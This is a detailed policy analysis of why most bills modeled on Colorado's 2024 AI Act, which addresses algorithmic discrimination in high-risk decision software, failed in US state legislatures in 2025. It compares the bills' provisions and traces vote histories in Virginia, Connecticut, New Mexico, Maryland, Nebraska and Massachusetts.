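# Why most Colorado-style algorithmic discrimination bills failed in US state legislatures in 2025

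## What did a Colorado-style bill require?

An algorithmic discrimination bill is a proposed law that would require companies to look for and prevent unlawful bias in the AI systems they sell or use. Colorado passed the first broad US state law of this kind in May 2024. It covered software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan, a home, insurance or medical care. In 2025, legislators in many other states introduced bills modeled on it. None became a new standalone law. Virginia's came closest, but the governor vetoed it.

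Suppose, for example, that an employer with 400 staff buys software that ranks job applications, and a recruiter interviews the top twenty applicants. The vendor trained the software on other employers' hiring records. If those employers rarely hired people with gaps in their work history, the software may learn to rank such people low, and many of them will be women who left work to raise children, or people who were ill. This can happen without anyone at either company intending it. The vendor may never see the rankings its customers get, the employer cannot see how the software produces them, and the rejected applicant may not know that software was involved.

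Lawyers call this kind of disproportionate harm to a protected group "disparate impact", and in US employment law it can be illegal even without intent to discriminate. But that law is mostly enforced after somebody notices the harm and complains. The Colorado-style bills would have required the vendor and the employer to look for it beforehand.

### The Colorado AI Act

The model for the 2025 bills was Senate Bill 24-205, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), known as the Colorado AI Act. It defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful differential treatment or impact, resulting from the use of AI, that disfavors people because of age, disability, race, sex or another protected trait. By including the word "unlawful", legislators relied on other laws to define what was illegal, and they added duties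 meant to catch violations early. They also exempted companies that use a system only to test for bias, or only to widen a pool of applicants to increase diversity.

Most of the duties applied only to "high-risk" systems, meaning AI that made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one. A consequential decision was one with a material legal or similarly significant effect on a person's access to education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services, or on their price or terms. The act defined a substantial factor broadly, as anything generated by an AI system that assisted in the decision and could alter its outcome. The recruiter in the example still chooses whom to interview, but the software's ranking is a substantial factor because it can drop an applicant from 15th place to 60th when only twenty people get interviews.

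The act also listed 18 technologies that would normally fall outside the high-risk category, including spreadsheets, calculators, spam filters and chatbots whose terms of use forbid discriminatory output. But a technology lost this exemption if it became a substantial factor in a consequential decision. For example, an employer that used a general chatbot to rank résumés would still have been using a high-risk system.

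**The vendor.** The act's term for a company that builds an AI system, or substantially changes one, is "developer". A developer of a high-risk system had to take reasonable care against the risks of algorithmic discrimination that it knew of or could reasonably foresee, within the uses it intended and contracted for. The more specific duties were about information:

- The vendor had to give the employer documents on the software's purpose and limits, the type of data behind it, how the vendor had tested it for performance and bias, and how staff should use and monitor it. In the example, this is where the employer would learn that the training data were past hiring decisions.
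- It had to supply, as far as feasible, what the employer needed for its own impact assessment.
- It had to post a public summary of the high-risk systems it sold and of how it managed the risks.
- If its own testing showed that the software had caused discrimination, or probably had, or if a customer sent a credible report of discrimination, it had 90 days to disclose the risks to the state attorney general and to every customer it knew of.

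The vendor could withhold trade secrets throughout.

A company that uses a high-risk system, such as an employer, is a "deployer" and had more duties than the system's developer. Besides the same general duty of care, the employer needed a risk management program with written principles, procedures and responsible staff for finding and reducing bias. The program had to be reasonable given the employer's size and a recognized framework. The act named two frameworks, the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard.

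The employer also had to complete an impact assessment when it deployed the software, at least once a year after that, and within 90 days of any substantial modification. This was a written review of the software's purpose, its inputs and outputs, the metrics the employer used to judge it, how staff monitored it, and whether it posed a foreseeable risk of discrimination. Under that last item, the employer would describe the problem with career gaps and anything it had done about it. Separately, the employer had to check every year whether the software was causing discrimination and, if it found any, notify the attorney general within 90 days.

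Before making a decision, an employer would have had to tell applicants that it was using a high-risk system and why, and explain in plain language how the system worked. After rejecting an applicant, it would have had to give the main reasons, including how and to what degree the software contributed, what type of data the software processed and where the data came from. The applicant could then have corrected wrong personal data and appealed, with a human reviewer if that was technically feasible. For example, an applicant ranked 60th because the software misread a date could have found out about the error, corrected the date and asked a person to look again.

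Employers with fewer than 50 full-time staff could skip the program, the assessment and the public website statement if they kept to the vendor's intended uses, did not train the system on their own data, and passed on any suitable impact assessment the vendor had given them. They still had to give applicants the notice, the explanation and the appeal.

The act set no numerical limit on how unequal a ranking could be and did not require an outside audit, so an employer could meet every listed duty and still be unsure whether it had taken "reasonable care". Legislators addressed this with a rebuttable presumption. If the attorney general sued over the career-gap rankings and the employer had met its specific duties, the court would presume that it had taken reasonable care unless the attorney general showed otherwise. A company also had a defense if it could prove that it had found and fixed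 a violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and that it followed a recognized framework.

Only the attorney general could enforce the act. A rejected job applicant could not sue under it but could still bring an ordinary discrimination claim. The act's presumption in the employer's favor applied only in cases brought by the attorney general, so it would not have helped the employer against the applicant's claim. Banks and insurers could satisfy the act by complying with certain rules set by their own regulators.

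Governor Jared Polis, who signed the act, urged lawmakers to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, according to the National Law Review, a legal publication. The act's duties were to begin on February 1, 2026, but Colorado postponed them and then replaced the law before they applied.

### How the 2025 bills differed

Sponsors in other states kept the split between developers and deployers, the duty of care and the impact assessment, but they raised some thresholds and lowered others. The table compares the Colorado act with three bills: HB 2094, the Virginia General Assembly's *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025), as the legislature passed it; HB 60, the New Mexico Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), as introduced; and SB 2, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in its early committee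 version.

| | Colorado act | Virginia HB 2094 | New Mexico HB 60 | Connecticut SB 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI output that counts as a substantial factor | Any basis for the decision | The principal basis, with no real human review | Even a partial basis | A basis, unless a person meaningfully considered the data and could change the output |
| Presumption of reasonable care | Yes | Yes, plus one for following NIST or ISO standards | No | Yes |
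| Duty to report discovered discrimination to the state | Yes | No | Yes | Only from 1,000 affected consumers |
| Appeal against a bad outcome | Yes | Only if the decision used data the person had not supplied | Yes | Only if the decision rested on inaccurate data |
| Lawsuits by consumers | No | No | Yes, for court orders and attorney fees | No |

Virginia's bill was much the narrowest. It treated a system as high-risk only if the system was "specifically intended" to make a consequential decision autonomously or to be a substantial factor in one. A general chatbot that an employer used to rank résumés would probably not have met that test. Specialist ranking software would have, but its output also had to be the "principal basis" of the decision, which the bill defined as use without human review or without meaningful human consideration. If a recruiter really read the applications, the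 law might not have applied to the process at all.

The vendor had other arguments under Virginia's bill, which excluded systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of finished human work, detect patterns in past decisions, or do preparatory work for an assessment. Ranking applicants for a recruiter looks much like preparatory work. The bill also exempted 19 technologies outright, without Colorado's condition that the exemption ends when the technology shapes a decision. And a system that conformed to the NIST framework or the ISO standard was presumed to meet the bill's related requirements. In Colorado, those standards helped a company show that its program was reasonable or mount a defense, but did not create that presumption.

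Virginia's bill did not clearly cover job applicants. Its definition of "consumer" excluded people acting in an employment context, but its list of consequential decisions included access to employment. Ogletree Deakins, an employment law firm, read the second provision as covering applicants. That seems the better reading, since listing employment would otherwise have little effect and the bill required courts to construe its exemptions narrowly. But applicants would have had a right to an explanation or an appeal only if the decision drew on data they had not submitted themselves, so an applicant judged by software on her résumé alone would have had neither. Violations carried a penalty of up to $1,000, or up to $10,000 if willful, and the attorney general could allow 45 days to fix the problem first. The law firm Greenberg Traurig judged the bill narrower than Colorado's act in its briefing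 *Virginia poised to become second state to enact comprehensive AI legislation*.

New Mexico's HB 60, by contrast, applied even when AI output was only a "partial basis" for a decision, so the recruiter's involvement would hardly have mattered. It required the vendor's summary of its training data to give the proportion of each age, ethnic, gender or racial group, which is roughly what an employer would need to suspect a skewed ranking. Companies that complied got no presumption of reasonable care. Once the state's justice department had issued its rules, due by January 2027, a rejected applicant could sue the vendor or the employer for a court order and attorney fees. The bill also made each violation an unfair practice under the state's existing consumer law.

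New Mexico's House Judiciary Committee rewrote the bill but kept consumers' right to sue. The original bill based the small-user exemption from impact assessments on the number of employees, while the rewrite limited it to users that affected fewer than fifty consumers. A five-person firm that screened a few hundred applicants would have lost its exemption. The rewrite let companies cure violations, but only until a year after the rules came out.

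Connecticut's SB 2 covered more kinds of company than Colorado's act but required less of them on some points. It added "integrators", firms that build another company's high-risk system into their own product, as when a payroll company adds a vendor's ranking tool to its software. The integrator and the developer had to sign a contract stating which of them would supply the documentation. Developers of general-purpose AI models had separate duties, including technical documentation and a copyright policy. However, a deployer of any size could contract out most of its program and assessment work to the developer, on conditions much like those Colorado set for small firms. By April the bill also gave companies a one-year grace period to correct violations, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2025), and it ruled out private lawsuits. The Senate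 amended the text again in May.

### Where the shared text came from

The four texts resemble each other even in odd details. Each lists AI-enabled video games among the technologies that are not normally high-risk. Legislators do copy from one another, but many of these legislators had also been meeting with each other.

Pluribus News, an outlet covering state politics, reported that James Maroney, a Democratic state senator in Connecticut, began planning a multistate group on AI policy in May 2023. More than 60 lawmakers from over half the states started meeting that September. Maroney chaired the steering committee, which included members from Colorado, Virginia and other states. Connecticut was working on the template before Colorado enacted it. *Connecticut Senate Bill 2 Two-Pager Cheat Sheet* (Rice, 2024), from April 2024, summarized an earlier SB 2 that set obligations for developers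 and deployers, gave consumers a right to appeal, and would have taken effect on February 1, 2026, the date Colorado then chose. "Colorado-style" therefore refers to the first state to enact the template, and Connecticut has at least as good a claim to its origin.

By October 2024 the group had grown to over 200 lawmakers from more than 45 states. Members announced in an open letter, IAPP's *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation*, that they would release draft model bills by the beginning of January 2025. Two of the Colorado act's sponsors, Robert Rodriguez and Brianna Titone, signed it alongside Maroney. The National Law Review reported that Virginia's HB 2094 drew on the Colorado act and on a model bill from the group. For New Mexico's bill, the evidence of a link is its wording. However, the letter stated that a model bill from some members implied no endorsement by the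 others, and the bills differ too much on lawsuits and human review for anyone to have enforced a common position.

The group's convener was the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a Washington think tank that takes money from corporations and foundations. FPF's *Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group* described it as a "neutral facilitator" that provided administrative support while the lawmakers set the agenda. On February 25, 2025, with the year's sessions under way, FPF added a notice that it no longer coordinated the group. Rice was its deputy director for US legislation, and in 2024 it had published *Setting the Stage*, a favorable piece on Connecticut's bill. FPF is also one of the main sources on what became of the 2025 bills. Its counts of bills and votes are easy to check against legislative records, but its explanations of why the bills failed deserve a little more caution because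 it had hosted the lawmakers who wrote those bills.

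## What happened to the bills in 2025?

*The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), published by FPF researchers in October 2025, tracked 210 bills in 42 states that could affect how private companies build or use AI. About 24 of them dealt with high-risk AI or with automated decision-making technology (ADMT), a newer term for software that makes or materially influences decisions about people. Nineteen of the 24 never moved past introduction, and five passed at least one chamber. Only Virginia's HB 2094 passed both chambers, and the governor did not sign it.

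The other four, which Gluck and colleagues list in a supplement, were Connecticut's SB 2, New York's S 1169, and California's AB 1018 and SB 420. They varied in how closely they followed Colorado's act. New York's bill would have banned any high-risk system that had not passed an independent audit, and AB 1018 also required outside audits, which Colorado did not. SB 420 was closer to the Colorado model, with impact assessments, notices and appeals. By October 2025, the New York and California bills had each passed one chamber. Both legislatures have two-year sessions, so those three bills could still advance in 2026.

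In FPF's count, "introduction" seems to cover everything short of a floor vote, since New Mexico's HB 60 won favorable reports from two committees but is not listed among the bills that advanced. The count is slightly low because FPF's chart of bills by state omits Nebraska, where LB 642 was plainly a bill of this kind. FPF also classified two measures that became law, one in Connecticut and one in Utah, under the same high-risk heading. Both amended existing laws, so they do not contradict the finding that no new standalone law passed.

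Other trackers report over 1,000 AI bills for the same year. The National Conference of State Legislatures listed 1,033, including bills on elections, criminal uses of AI, education and energy, but only about 30% of the bills it tracked placed obligations on industry. FPF left out bills that only mention AI in passing, changes to criminal law, and most bills on subjects such as elections, agriculture and workforce training. Colorado-style bills were therefore a very small part of the larger total, and the success rate of all AI bills is a poor guide to how they fared.

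Most bills of any kind fail. By FPF's figures, about 9% of the 210 bills had either become law or were awaiting a governor's decision after passing both chambers. At that rate, 24 bills would produce about two laws on average, and would produce none roughly one time in ten if their chances were independent. The count alone is therefore weak evidence that legislators were especially hostile to this model. The individual histories are more informative because "failed" covers several outcomes: a veto in Virginia, heavy cuts in Connecticut before time ran out, death at adjournment in New Mexico and Maryland, and a second year of waiting in Nebraska and Massachusetts.

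### Virginia: passed and vetoed

Delegate Michelle Maldonado, a Democrat, sponsored HB 2094. Plural Policy's *HB 2094* (2025), a log of the bill's votes, shows narrow margins from the start. The House technology committee approved it 12–10 on January 27, 2025, and the Appropriations Committee approved it by the same margin four days later. Each committee rewrote the text. The full House adopted the Appropriations version, added amendments from Maldonado, and passed the bill 51–47 on February 4.

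Two Senate committees supported the bill by wider margins, 9–3 with three abstentions and then 9–4, and the first rewrote it again. The full Senate passed it 21–19 on February 19. Because the text had changed, the House had to vote again, and it agreed to the Senate's version 52–46 the next day. Democrats held 51 of the 100 House seats and 21 of the 40 Senate seats at the time, so the floor tallies were close to a party-line split.

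Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, received the bill on March 11 and vetoed it on March 24, the last day he could act. The House sustained the veto on April 2. An override would have required two-thirds of the members present in each chamber. With the same 98 delegates voting, supporters would have needed 66 votes, and they had never had more than 52. In a full Senate they would have needed 27, and they had 21.

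On February 6, two days after the first vote in the Virginia House, Tanner Jones of the Cicero Institute, a Texas-based think tank, told Nebraska senators that Virginia's bill already looked very unlikely to pass. He cited press coverage and signals from the governor's office. The Nebraska Legislature's *Judiciary Committee February 6, 2025* (2025) is the transcript of that hearing, which was on Nebraska's own bill.

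### Connecticut: cut back, then no House vote

Connecticut Senator James Maroney's SB 2 began as one of the broadest bills of the year. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, judged the original version much more expansive than Colorado's act. According to Gluck and colleagues, the Senate passed a version cut back so far that it dealt mainly with transparency. The House did not vote on it before the session ended.

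The Senate vote therefore shows that a majority of senators would accept disclosure rules, but it is poor evidence of support for the Colorado model. FPF's supplement can mislead here because it lists SB 2 among the bills that passed a chamber but describes it as including impact assessments, governance programs and a right of appeal, which are all features of the broader framework. Maroney did get some rules on automated decisions into law that year, through an amendment to the state's privacy act.

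### New Mexico and Maryland: died at adjournment

In New Mexico, Representative Christine Chandler, a Democrat from Los Alamos, told The Daily Lobo, the state university's student newspaper, that HB 60 was not a "message bill" and that she was dedicated to moving it forward (*Anti-algorithmic discrimination bill introduced to New Mexico Legislature*). FastDemocracy's *HB 60* (2025) records that the House Consumer and Public Affairs Committee recommended the bill on February 3, 2025, and that the Judiciary Committee recommended its own rewrite on February 25. The full House never voted on the bill.

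The records differ on when the bill died. FastDemocracy lists "Action Postponed Indefinitely" on February 25, while BillTrack50 (2025) lists the bill as dead on March 22, the last day of the session. The later date is more plausible because the House is unlikely to have shelved the bill on the same day a committee recommended a new text for it.

Kara Williams of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, testified for the bill, according to EPIC (2025). *New Mexico is quietly launching one of the best AI transparency bills* (2025) presented it as a stronger version of Colorado's act. The US Chamber of Commerce wrote to the first committee's chair on January 30. In that letter, Richards (2025) called Chandler's goal laudable but objected to letting consumers sue, warned about a patchwork of state laws, and asked for a study of what New Mexico law already covered. The committee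 approved the bill four days later.

State agencies gave legislators more specific reasons to hesitate. In *Fiscal Impact Report*, Hilla (2025) collected their comments for the Legislative Finance Committee and put the bill's cost at "indeterminate but minimal", starting in fiscal year 2027. Some of the comments are hard to reconcile with that estimate. The Department of Information Technology expected significant administrative and financial effects because the bill would also have treated state agencies as developers or deployers. It warned that without extra money, agencies might delay or drop AI tools for licensing and benefits. It proposed exempting agencies if it and the state's cybersecurity office got authority over their use of AI. The Economic Development Department expected higher costs for local businesses and less innovation.

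Other comments concerned whether anyone could apply the law. Sandia National Laboratories, a federal research center, noted that no best practices yet existed for detecting bias and that the available measures sometimes conflict. It preferred a bill focused on transparency. The Higher Education Department doubted that residents would know when software had discriminated against them. Even after a credible complaint, investigators might not be able to learn how a "black-box" model reached its result. In the earlier example, the state might be able to show that the hiring software ranked women lower, but not why. The Health Care Authority also said the bill didn't define the criteria for discrimination, but it wanted the bill to require human review of appeals, not just allow it.

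The New Mexico Department of Justice, which would have written and enforced the rules, was less worried. Its staff analysis, *Agency Bill Analysis* (Mendez, 2025), found no significant issues and two technical ones. The bill let companies mark documents as "proprietary information", a category that the state's public records law does not mention, and one clause might have let a city change how the act applied locally. Mendez also noted that the bill provided no money for the new work, though the department had time to request some. If the bill failed, Mendez wrote, the "status quo would persist."

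Maryland's SB 936 did not get as far. Senator Katie Fry Hester introduced it on February 3, and the Senate Finance Committee heard it on February 27. Her filings included the open letter from the multistate lawmakers' group. The official witness list, Maryland General Assembly's *Committee Testimony and Witness Signup* (2025), has 13 people registered as favorable with amendments and eight as unfavorable. The 13 represented groups that are unlikely to have all wanted the same amendments, including the AFL-CIO, Consumer Reports, the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Maryland Tech Council and an insurers' association. The eight opponents included the state chamber of commerce, carmakers and two technology industry groups, TechNet and Chamber of Progress. Bankers registered no position, but Maryland Bankers Association's *SB 936* (2025) asked the committee to take more time instead of passing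 the bill.

Enforcement looked more expensive in Maryland than in New Mexico. The attorney general's office told legislative analysts that it might need up to 11 more staff, at a cost of up to $1.4 million in the first year and $1.8 million a year by 2030. In the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2025), the analysts wrote that costs would probably rise at least a little, but that they couldn't tell whether the office would need extra staff without knowing how many complaints it would receive.

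The Finance Committee seems never to have voted on SB 936. The last entry in FastDemocracy's *Consumer Protection* (2025) is the hearing notice, and BillTrack50's *MD SB936* (2025) lists the bill as dead on April 8, just after the session closed. A related House bill from Delegate Lily Qi got as far as a hearing on March 4, according to Maryland General Assembly's *Consumer Protection* (2025). Legislators instead passed HB 956 to set up a workgroup on AI. The Maryland Department of Legislative Services said the workgroup would study subjects including the regulation of AI in decisions that significantly affect people's lives, a question SB 936 would have settled.

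### Nebraska and Massachusetts: carried over into 2026

Senator Eliot Bostar's LB 642 needed to pass only one chamber because Nebraska has a single-chamber legislature. Bostar introduced the bill on January 22, 2025, and the Judiciary Committee heard it on February 6. When the chair called for supporters, nobody came forward at first. Then Dianne Plock, a Lincoln resident, testified that she was for the bill "to a certain extent" but also against it, and that she wanted amendments. Five opponents and four neutral witnesses followed. Six written comments supported the bill and seven opposed it.

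Bostar had spent about a week gathering feedback and drafting amendments, which helped persuade some industry groups to testify as neutral. Community bankers dropped their opposition when he agreed to fix a conflict between two exemptions for banks. The state's insurers had secured tighter wording for their exemption. TechNet, which would oppose Maryland's bill three weeks later, stayed neutral in Nebraska and praised the bill for giving companies a chance to correct violations. A computer outage kept the committee from seeing the amendment that contained some of these changes.

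The opponents were harder to satisfy. Laurel Oetken of Tech Nebraska, a trade association that also spoke for three chambers of commerce, said the amendments might ease its concerns. She complained that a small firm would lose its exemption if it put its own data into an AI system. Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, which promotes new technology, wanted the duties to fall only on deployers, and wanted an exemption for developers of open models, which anyone can download. But Jones opposed any bill that kept a Colorado-style framework for high-risk systems or consequential decisions, and John Gage of Americans for Prosperity, a free-market group, doubted that any amendment could win his support.

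In his closing remarks, Bostar said that everyone who had proposed changes to him beforehand had got what they wanted, and that no opponent had proposed any. That was true of the opponents who testified, although Oetken said some of her association's members had been talking to his office. Bostar also said that groups that usually favor consumer protection had found the bill too weak. By then he had persuaded several industries not to fight the bill, but he had almost nobody to argue for it. Nebraska Public Media's *AI consumer protection bill heard in Nebraska legislature* (2025) reported that he planned to keep amending the bill before it reached the floor.

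LegiScan's *NE LB642* (2025) shows no committee vote on Nebraska's bill. The bill carried over on January 7, 2026, and the legislature postponed it indefinitely on April 17.

In Massachusetts, Representatives David Rogers and Andres Vargas sponsored H.97. A joint committee heard it and 13 other bills in under two and a half hours on September 11, 2025, according to Massachusetts Legislature's *Hearing Details* (2025). Much of the argument that day was about a different bill, which would restrict how employers use software to monitor and manage workers. Labor groups praised that bill, and industry representatives urged caution, as Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Urge Caution on Massachusetts AI, ‘Bossware’ Bills* (2025) reported. Mittelsteadt, a researcher at the libertarian Cato Institute, sent the committee a statement on AI bills generally, warning that heavy or inconsistent state rules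 could themselves put consumers at risk.

The committee reported H.97 favorably on December 24, 2025, along with a related bill, H.94, and sent H.97 to the House Ways and Means Committee. It was still there on November 27, 2026, according to the official history, *An Act protecting consumers in interactions with artificial intelligence systems* (Massachusetts Legislature, 2025). Formal sessions used to end on July 31 of the term's second year. Healy's *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore* (2026) explains that new rules allow later formal sessions for bills in conference committees, but H.97 had no conference committee because it had not passed either chamber. It can now pass only in an informal session, where a single objection can stop a bill, before the term ends in January 2027.

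| State | Bill | Furthest stage | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | HB 2094 | Passed both chambers | Governor vetoed it on March 24, 2025; House sustained the veto on April 2 |
| Connecticut | SB 2 | Passed the Senate after heavy cuts | Died without a House vote when the 2025 session ended |
| New York | S 1169 | Passed the Senate | Still short of final passage in October 2025 |
| California | AB 1018 | Passed the Assembly | Still short of final passage in October 2025 |
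| California | SB 420 | Passed the Senate | Still short of final passage in October 2025 |
| New Mexico | HB 60 | Favorable reports from two House committees | Died at adjournment, March 22, 2025 |
| Maryland | SB 936 | Senate committee hearing | Died at adjournment, April 2025 |
| Nebraska | LB 642 | Committee hearing | Carried over; legislature postponed it indefinitely on April 17, 2026 |
| Massachusetts | H.97 | Favorable report from a joint committee | Carried over; still in House Ways and Means on November 27, 2026 |

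## Why did they fail?

Most bills fail, so the failure of the Colorado-style bills needs explaining only if they failed more often than comparable bills. Of the 210 AI bills that Gluck and colleagues tracked, 20 (9.5%) succeeded. If each of the 24 bills on high-risk AI had that same chance of success, independently of the others, the chance that all 24 would fail was (1 − 20/210)^24, or about 9%.

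The result changes a great deal with the comparison group:

| Comparison group | Success rate | Chance that all 24 bills fail |
|---|---|---|
| All 210 bills, counting only the 11 that governors had signed | 5.2% | 27% |
| All 210 bills, counting the 20 that FPF called enacted | 9.5% | 9% |
| About 147 bills that regulated industry directly | 14% | 3% |
| Bills on particular uses of AI, such as health care or hiring | 15% | 2% |
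| Bills on particular technologies, such as chatbots | 24% | 0.1% |

The 14% rate leaves out the roughly 30% of bills about government's own use of AI, because FPF's count of 20 enacted bills excludes those that deal only with such use.

FPF counted a bill as enacted once it had passed both chambers, and nine of the 20 bills it counted were still waiting for a governor's decision. Virginia's HB 2094 would have met that standard until Governor Youngkin vetoed it, so it is fairer to say that one of the 24 bills passed both chambers. If each of the 24 had a 9.5% chance of passing both chambers, one or none would do so about 32% of the time. With a 24% chance, that would happen about 1% of the time.

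The bills were also far from independent. Their sponsors shared text and met with each other, and the bills faced many of the same opponents in the same political year. This made them more likely to all fail together, so the true chances of that are probably higher than those in the table. Colorado-style bills therefore seem to have done worse than bills on chatbots or generated images, but it is hard to show that they did worse than AI bills in general.

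### Cost and small firms

In *Governor's Veto* (2025), Virginia Governor Youngkin objected to HB 2094 mostly on economic grounds. He wrote that the bill would harm job creation, business investment and access to new technology. He thought its "rigid framework" did not suit a fast-changing industry and would most burden small firms and startups without large compliance departments. He did not estimate the cost.

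On February 19, a day before the House's final vote, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) had asked him to veto the bill. It objected that the bill offered small businesses no explicit relief, unlike Virginia's privacy law, and that nobody had studied how the liability and assessment rules would affect them. A comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives this objection some support. It found that the bill put more duties on deployers, which include schools and small companies, than on developers. It also expressed doubt that a public school could implement the fifty-page ISO standard.

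The best-known cost figure came from Chamber of Progress, a technology industry coalition. Its head, Adam Kovacevich, wrote in the Virginia news site Cardinal News that compliance could cost the state's "AI stakeholders" $290 million, plus more with each model update. The trade publication CIO Dive dated the coalition's analysis to February 2025. Other accounts put the cost to AI developers at nearly $30 million. Ogletree Deakins attributed this figure to unnamed industry analysts, while National Law Review's *Virginia's Governor Vetos AI Bill* (2025) included it in a summary of Youngkin's veto message, so a reader could easily think the figure was his.

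Both numbers could come from one analysis in which developers pay about a tenth of the total, or one could be a decimal error. None of these accounts gives a method, so neither explanation can be confirmed. Kovacevich valued Virginia's whole AI sector at $1.71 billion, so $290 million would be about 17% of it. That share is more plausible if most of the cost fell on banks, hospitals and employers outside the sector.

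The Virginia Institute for Public Policy (2025) warned of annual costs of $10,000 to $500,000 for a small business and more than $10 million for a large corporation. If the figure for large corporations were right, thirty of them alone would exceed the Chamber of Progress total. Renee Ding, who manages a philanthropy fund for Democratic candidates, replied to Kovacevich in Cardinal News (2025) that the industry's figures "border on fraud", but offered no estimate of her own.

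The Virginia Department of Planning and Budget's *State Fiscal Impact Statement* (2025) estimated that the attorney general's office would need at least two more lawyers and an investigator to enforce the law, at $425,475 a year from fiscal year 2027. This estimate covers only enforcement, so it can't be used to check estimates of what companies would spend. In *Testimony in Opposition to VA HB 2094*, Thierer (2025) complained that no state agency had analyzed the wider effect on business. Supporters had no such study either.

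Public cost does not explain which bills advanced. Rinehart (2025), in *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill*, quoted a state analysis which found that AB 1018 might cost California's agencies hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Rinehart also asked four AI models to estimate the bill's cost to business. Their estimates, which Rinehart called rough, ranged from billions to low trillions of dollars over ten years, even if only 5% of businesses had to comply. AB 1018 still passed one chamber, while New Mexico's HB 60, which legislative staff expected to cost the state very little, never got a floor vote.

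Virginia's governor can return a bill with proposed amendments instead of vetoing it, and an exemption for small firms would have answered Youngkin's most specific objection. The sponsor, Delegate Maldonado, had signaled that she would keep negotiating before the law took effect in 2026, according to Pluribus News' *Youngkin AI veto signals growing anti-regulation push* (2025). The law firm Davis Polk noted that people already saw the bill as friendlier to business than Colorado's act. Youngkin vetoed it anyway, which suggests that he objected to the framework itself and that a version that cost businesses less might not have satisfied him.

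### Existing law

Youngkin also wrote that Virginia already had many laws on discrimination, privacy and consumer protection. The Chamber wanted legislators to rely on those laws first and add new rules only where they found a gap. It said the bill did not fit with the Virginia Human Rights Act, and that the General Assembly had not checked whether existing law covered the harms in question. Thierer, a fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told a House subcommittee that any algorithmic discrimination was "already flatly illegal".

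Critics were right on the narrow point, because HB 2094, like Colorado's act, dealt only with discrimination that was already unlawful. Supporters of such laws reply that people cannot contest a decision if they do not know that a machine made it. Consumer Reports (2025) argued that people need to know how companies make decisions about them to use the rights they already have. It cited a résumé-screening program that had identified playing high school lacrosse and being named Jared as the two best predictors of job performance. Applicants rejected by that program would not see that it had used these factors.

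The Virginia bill would have required less disclosure than supporters of such laws wanted. Consumer Reports pointed out that it required advance notice only when a high-risk system was used "to interact with a consumer". A landlord's scoring software usually has no contact with the tenant, so the requirement usually would not apply. A company could also decide for itself that the software was not the "principal basis" of its decisions. It would then not have to disclose anything, which would make its judgment hard to challenge. New York City's law on hiring software used similar wording, and researchers at Cornell University found very low compliance, which they attributed partly to the definition.

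Consumer Reports worried that an employer might comply with the new statute while violating ordinary employment law, which could confuse juries, and that courts might apply its weaker standard under older civil rights statutes. It wanted to ban discriminatory tools outright instead of imposing a duty of care. Both sides therefore had reasons to prefer the older laws to this bill.

The argument that existing discrimination laws were enough does not fully explain why the bills failed in 2025, because Colorado also had such laws when it passed its act in 2024.

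### Likeness to the EU AI Act

Thierer told the Virginia subcommittee that HB 2094 was "essentially modelled after E.U. AI policy", which treats innovators as "guilty until proven innocent". He blamed such rules for Europe's shortage of large technology companies, and predicted that Virginia's developers would have to wait for officials to interpret vague terms in a politicized permitting process. That prediction does not fit the bill the legislature passed, which required no permits. Companies would have written their own assessments, and the attorney general could have acted against violations.

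Laura Caroli's CSIS paper *After the Virginia AI Bill Was Vetoed, What's Next for State-Level AI* compared the two texts in detail and found real borrowing. Both sort AI by the risk of its use, give companies credit for following recognized standards, and require labels on AI-generated content in very similar terms. Both also exclude the same four kinds of system from the high-risk category, including those that do a narrow procedural task or preparatory work.

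But Caroli found the differences far larger. The EU act runs to almost 90,000 words and Virginia's bill to about 6,000. The EU act regulates each AI system as a product, so a company with ten high-risk systems must make all ten meet technical requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and cybersecurity. Virginia's bill regulated only the organizations. Caroli counted nineteen requirements and obligations for developers and four for deployers under the EU act, compared with two and three under Virginia's bill. EU fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million, compared with $10,000 for a willful violation under Virginia's bill.

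Some of the provisions borrowed from the EU act weakened Virginia's bill. Consumer Reports asked senators to delete the four exclusions closest to the EU text, because a company might describe résumé screening as a narrow procedural task. The presumption for companies that follow industry standards also benefited businesses. The law firm Steptoe (2025) judged the Colorado and Virginia texts less burdensome than the EU act.

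The comparison with Europe could still have hurt the bills politically without being accurate, but there is little sign that it decided any outcome. Youngkin did not mention Europe in his veto message. Gluck and colleagues noted that Republican-controlled Texas and Montana passed laws on government use of AI with elements similar to the EU act's list of prohibited practices. The comparison seems to have mattered mostly for bills that regulated private companies.

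### Federal signals

President Trump repealed President Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, and three days later signed his own executive order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. In a speech in Paris on February 11, Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off". The R Street Institute's *Letter to Virginia Governor Glenn Youngkin in Opposition to VA HB 2094* (2025), dated February 20, cited Trump's order and quoted Vance's warning. A month later, Youngkin wrote that the bill risked "stifling the AI industry as it is taking off".

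The matching phrase suggests a link to federal policy, but the phrase is common and Youngkin did not mention federal policy. Law firms inferred the link mainly from timing and party affiliation. Frankfurt Kurnit wrote that the veto aligned with the federal stance. *Veto of Virginia AI Bill Raises Questions About the Future of State-Level* (Levi and Ridgway, 2025) suggested that the veto might show state Republicans adopting that stance, especially toward rules against bias. Neither offered evidence from inside the governor's office.

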